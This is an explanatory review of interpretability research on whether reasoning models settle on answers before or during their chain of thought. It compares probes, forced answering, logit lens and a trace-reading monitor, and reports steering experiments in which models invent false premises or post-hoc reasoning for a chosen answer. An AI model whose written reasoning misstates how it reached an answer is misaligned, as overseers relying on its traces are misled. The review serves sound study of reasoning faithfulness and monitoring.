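| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
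|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers instructed the monitor to withhold a prediction if it was unsure, so some of the gap on recall questions comes from withheld predictions. But the monitor had the same instructions for both question sets, so this alone is unlikely to explain why the gap was so much larger on one set. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux, which could have made it worse on the science questions. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same difference.

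A rate near zero means that the two methods improved at about the same speed, though one could still be more accurate than the other. Even on the science questions, the probe and forced answering remained somewhat more accurate than the monitor. The contrast between easy and hard questions is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the science questions was still about half its rate on the recall questions.

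Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55.4 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, 73.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88.0 per cent for the full model. Larger models probably know more of the answers before they start writing. *Chain-of-Probe*, which tracked models' confidence step by step, also found that reasoning was often unnecessary, especially on problems that took few steps to solve.

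### Turning points in the text

Traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", which look like a change of mind. The monitor labelled these turning points as backtracking, realisations or reconsiderations, and the researchers compared them with the probe's output.

In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave the same answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe.

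The rates support a weaker claim. A 100-step trace from R1 would have about 4.5 turning points if the model was less confident and two if it was confident throughout. According to the probe, the model's answer would not change at those two. The comparison is also between whole traces, so difficult questions could make a model both less confident and more likely to write "Wait", even if no particular "Wait" coincided with a shift.

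To test the timing directly, the researchers counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 per cent between two steps, then looked for turning points in the next ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59 per cent of shifts and appeared in 35 per cent of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond turning points were more common when there had been no shift. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift. Readers therefore can't assume that the model's answer probabilities shifted where a change of mind appears in the text.

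Two of R1's traces show how much individual cases can differ. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the eventual answer more than 90 per cent throughout. The other question was about the output of a short Python program. The probe rose to 90 per cent for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. This is close to an ordinary change of mind, except that the model found the decisive detail in the original question rather than receiving new information.

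Even a turning point that coincides with a shift may not have caused it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much individual steps affected the final prediction. Most steps, which they called "decorative", had minimal effect, while a smaller number had a strong influence.

### A search that found almost nothing

A forum report, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about when answers become readable. It tested linear probes on Gemma 3 27B using 500 two-option questions. Traces averaged 260 tokens, and the probes covered the last 100. Probe accuracy stayed near chance until about 40 tokens from the end and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The report suggests that the model used its trace as a scratchpad and worked out the answer at the end.

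That may be true of some questions, but the choice of probe could also explain the result. Each probe used the activations at a single token, like the linear probes that failed on R1. The report suggests that information about the answer might be spread across the trace and proposes trying a probe with attention next. Boppana and colleagues' results support this proposal, although they studied different models. The sample was also small, with 500 independent questions and about 5,000 activations per token, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns.

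In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to track a model's beliefs on logical problems and to separate the steps that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible. They cut the trace short and asked the model how confident it was. According to the report on Gemma, a model could recognise such a question as an audit and give a plausible number instead of its real confidence. A probe avoids this problem because the model isn't asked anything, but the probe has to be trained, and a poor one can miss an answer the model would have given if asked.

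### Answers before the first word of reasoning

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think? (2024)* distinguishes models that settle on an answer while reading the problem from models that begin to solve it once they start writing. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers settled before writing in five chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion fitted some premises.

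The researchers recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began to reason. They averaged these over the questions to which the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts yes. Cox and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, which is the concordance index from Smolin and Wilder's study applied to yes-or-no answers. Random guessing scores 0.5 here too. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

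| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Sports | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

The linear probe probably worked here because it always read the same token and because its task was easier. All the anachronism questions share a concept, roughly "this is impossible", that one direction can represent. In the Gemma experiment, the probe had to predict whether the correct answer was listed first or second, across questions on unrelated subjects.

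The first row is puzzling because if the model had settled its answer before reasoning, it should have done as well without reasoning, but its accuracy was almost 12 points lower. Part of the explanation may be that the prompts without reasoning had different examples and instructions. When the researchers kept the original prompt and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, Qwen changed only 6 per cent of the anachronism answers it had originally got right, which is consistent with settling on an answer early. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version that supported the wrong answer, it changed 78 per cent of them. So even when an answer can be detected inside the model before it writes anything, the written reasoning can still change it.

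The probe was fairly weak on logical deduction (last row), yet Qwen changed only 10 per cent of its correct answers when its reasoning was removed. It could evidently answer many of these questions without a reasoning trace, even though the probe had trouble detecting the answers in advance.

### Pushing the activations toward the other answer

A probe can predict an answer from something that plays no part in producing it. To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, in which researchers change the activations while the model runs. At every token the model wrote, they replaced the activations x in one layer with

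x + αw

where a positive α pushes the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the wrong answer. With strong enough steering, more than half of the answers flipped.

That figure means little by itself, because a model reduced to guessing by the steering would also get half of these questions wrong. To check for this, the researchers steered the models equally hard in random directions at right angles to w, which flipped up to about half of the answers in some models. Steering along w always flipped more, which suggests that this direction does affect the answer. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers.

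The experiment shows that pushing along w throughout the trace changes the answer. It doesn't show that the early answer, in the model's state before the reasoning, normally determines the final one, because the researchers left the activations at the colon as they were. They changed the activations at every token after the prompt, including those at which the model gave its answer.

The effect also did not carry over to GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Probes on its activations were much weaker, except on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on the reasoning trace.

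### Conclusions that don't follow and premises that aren't true

In one of the two main errors in the steered models' traces, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged that same statement implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that this shows the answer bypassing the text, since nothing in the reasoning supported the answer.

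In others, the model invented a premise that implied the wrong answer, which the researchers call confabulation. In one problem, the golfer Mel finished above Ada. The model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and validly inferred from this false premise that Ada had come first.

Suppose someone steered a model toward concluding that Anna was never worried. A non-entailing trace might contain an argument that worried people can concentrate, but still end with the conclusion that she was never worried. A confabulated trace might include a detail absent from the prompt, such as that her friend had found her calm all week. A reader who checked only the logic would notice the flaw in the first trace but accept the second.

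Many traces fitted neither description. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify them. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so the steering probably damaged the steered model's reasoning in many of them. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 traces again, it gave 81.5 per cent of them the same label.

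When the model invents premises, it may have chosen the answer first and then made up support for it. But steering toward "plausible" could also change how the model represents the facts, in which case the trace might be an accurate record of reasoning from false information. Cox and colleagues point out that the inventions closely fit the wrong answer, which is hard to explain as general confusion, though a more specific effect on the facts remains possible.

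*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* located the early leaning more precisely. In three model families, the activations at the end of each answer option encoded whether the model judged that option correct. Steering these activations made the models invent reasoning for the option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics, which fits the difference between recall and science questions.

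### Comparing commitment and text at each step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared models' internal commitment to an answer with their written reasoning, step by step, in nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which applies to earlier layers the calculation that a model normally uses on its last layer to choose the next token. They counted the model as committed if this gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and they counted the text as having reached the answer when the correct answer first appeared in it.

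Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model becomes committed at step 3, and the text reaches the answer at step 8. The two measures disagree at steps 3 to 7 and agree at the other five, so the alignment is 50 per cent. Alignment averaged 61.9 per cent across all models and problems. Of the mismatches the researchers detected, 58.0 per cent were steps that left the commitment measure almost unchanged. They interpret these steps as the model continuing to write after it had settled on an answer.

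Interventions on the text support that interpretation. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Stopping the model at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping it at a random step. The committed answer also never changed during these steps, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected the steps for showing almost no change.

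The alignment figure is less reliable. A trace that lists every option will contain the correct answer long before the model settles on it. Alignment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 89.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version and 89.7 per cent for the 32-billion one. Such closely related models seem unlikely to differ that much in how they reason, so the measure may be sensitive to something else, such as the format of the answers.

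Li and colleagues also found lower alignment where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), though this correlation depended heavily on one set of planning problems. Alignment was almost unrelated to a separate measure of early commitment (a correlation of 0.05), so a low alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that the model decided early. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that answers are readable early mainly on easy questions.

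### What a readable answer leaves open

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer even if the model doesn't believe it. For Goldstein and Levinstein, a belief must be a representation that guides behaviour, and successful prediction alone doesn't show that a representation does so. Steering comes closer to showing it, although Cox and colleagues themselves doubt that the models have a feature that means "my answer is A". They think the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer in the context of a particular question. Such a representation may be enough for studying revision if it changes when the evidence does and the answer changes with it.

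A probe also shows the model's likely answer but not the reason for it. Suppose a psychiatrist says Anna is coping well and cites as evidence that she read through a long contract. The probe might show a jump toward that conclusion, but the jump would look the same whether the model deferred to the psychiatrist or found the evidence convincing. An experimenter would still have to vary the speaker and the argument separately, but could read the probe after each piece of information to see when the change occurred.

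Finally, the rest of the trace can still be useful after an early commitment. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence and used the probe's answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. A model that had answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly would now get about 873 right. The extra text made no difference to most answers, but it seems to have corrected a few, as it did in the Python example. People who are fairly sure of an answer may also check it in case they have made a mistake.

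### From exam questions to new evidence

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with fixed correct answers and give the model all the information at the start, so when its leaning changes, it is responding to its own text. None of the main experiments introduces a contradiction halfway through and tracks how the model processes it.

Tsujimura and colleagues come closer to that situation with a behavioural test. In their multiple-choice questions, whichever option the model picks counts as correct, and the test measures whether the model's belief stays consistent as the context grows. Making the model larger didn't by itself improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. That training also increased logical failures, so a model can hold consistent beliefs and still make more mistakes in reasoning from them.

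It is hard to predict which of the exam results would hold for Anna's problem. The problem is short and draws on everyday knowledge, as many recall questions do, so a model might settle on an answer before it writes anything. But the model also has to reconcile several premises, and the early probes did worst on logical deduction. A probe trained on the model's own final choices could show when the model settles on an answer. Li and colleagues' method wouldn't work here because it tracks the probability of the correct answer, and Anna's problem has no correct answer.

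An experimenter could use similar problems about other people to train two probes, one for whether the model accepts the rule about worry and one for whether it accepts that Anna is worried. Both readings should be high before the friend's report. If the rule reading fell as soon as the model had read the report, and the model then wrote a page weighing the rule against the fact, that deliberation would probably be post-hoc. If both readings stayed high until the model wrote that some people cope well with worry, and only the rule reading fell after that, the trace would at least match the timing of the change. The experimenter would still have to remove the sentence about coping to find out whether it caused the change.

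Measuring belief revision during role-play would require another probe, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that a character's answers can change while the model's own representation of what is true stays the same. A probe trained to predict Maria's answer could show that she had given up the rule, even if the output of a probe for truth did not change.
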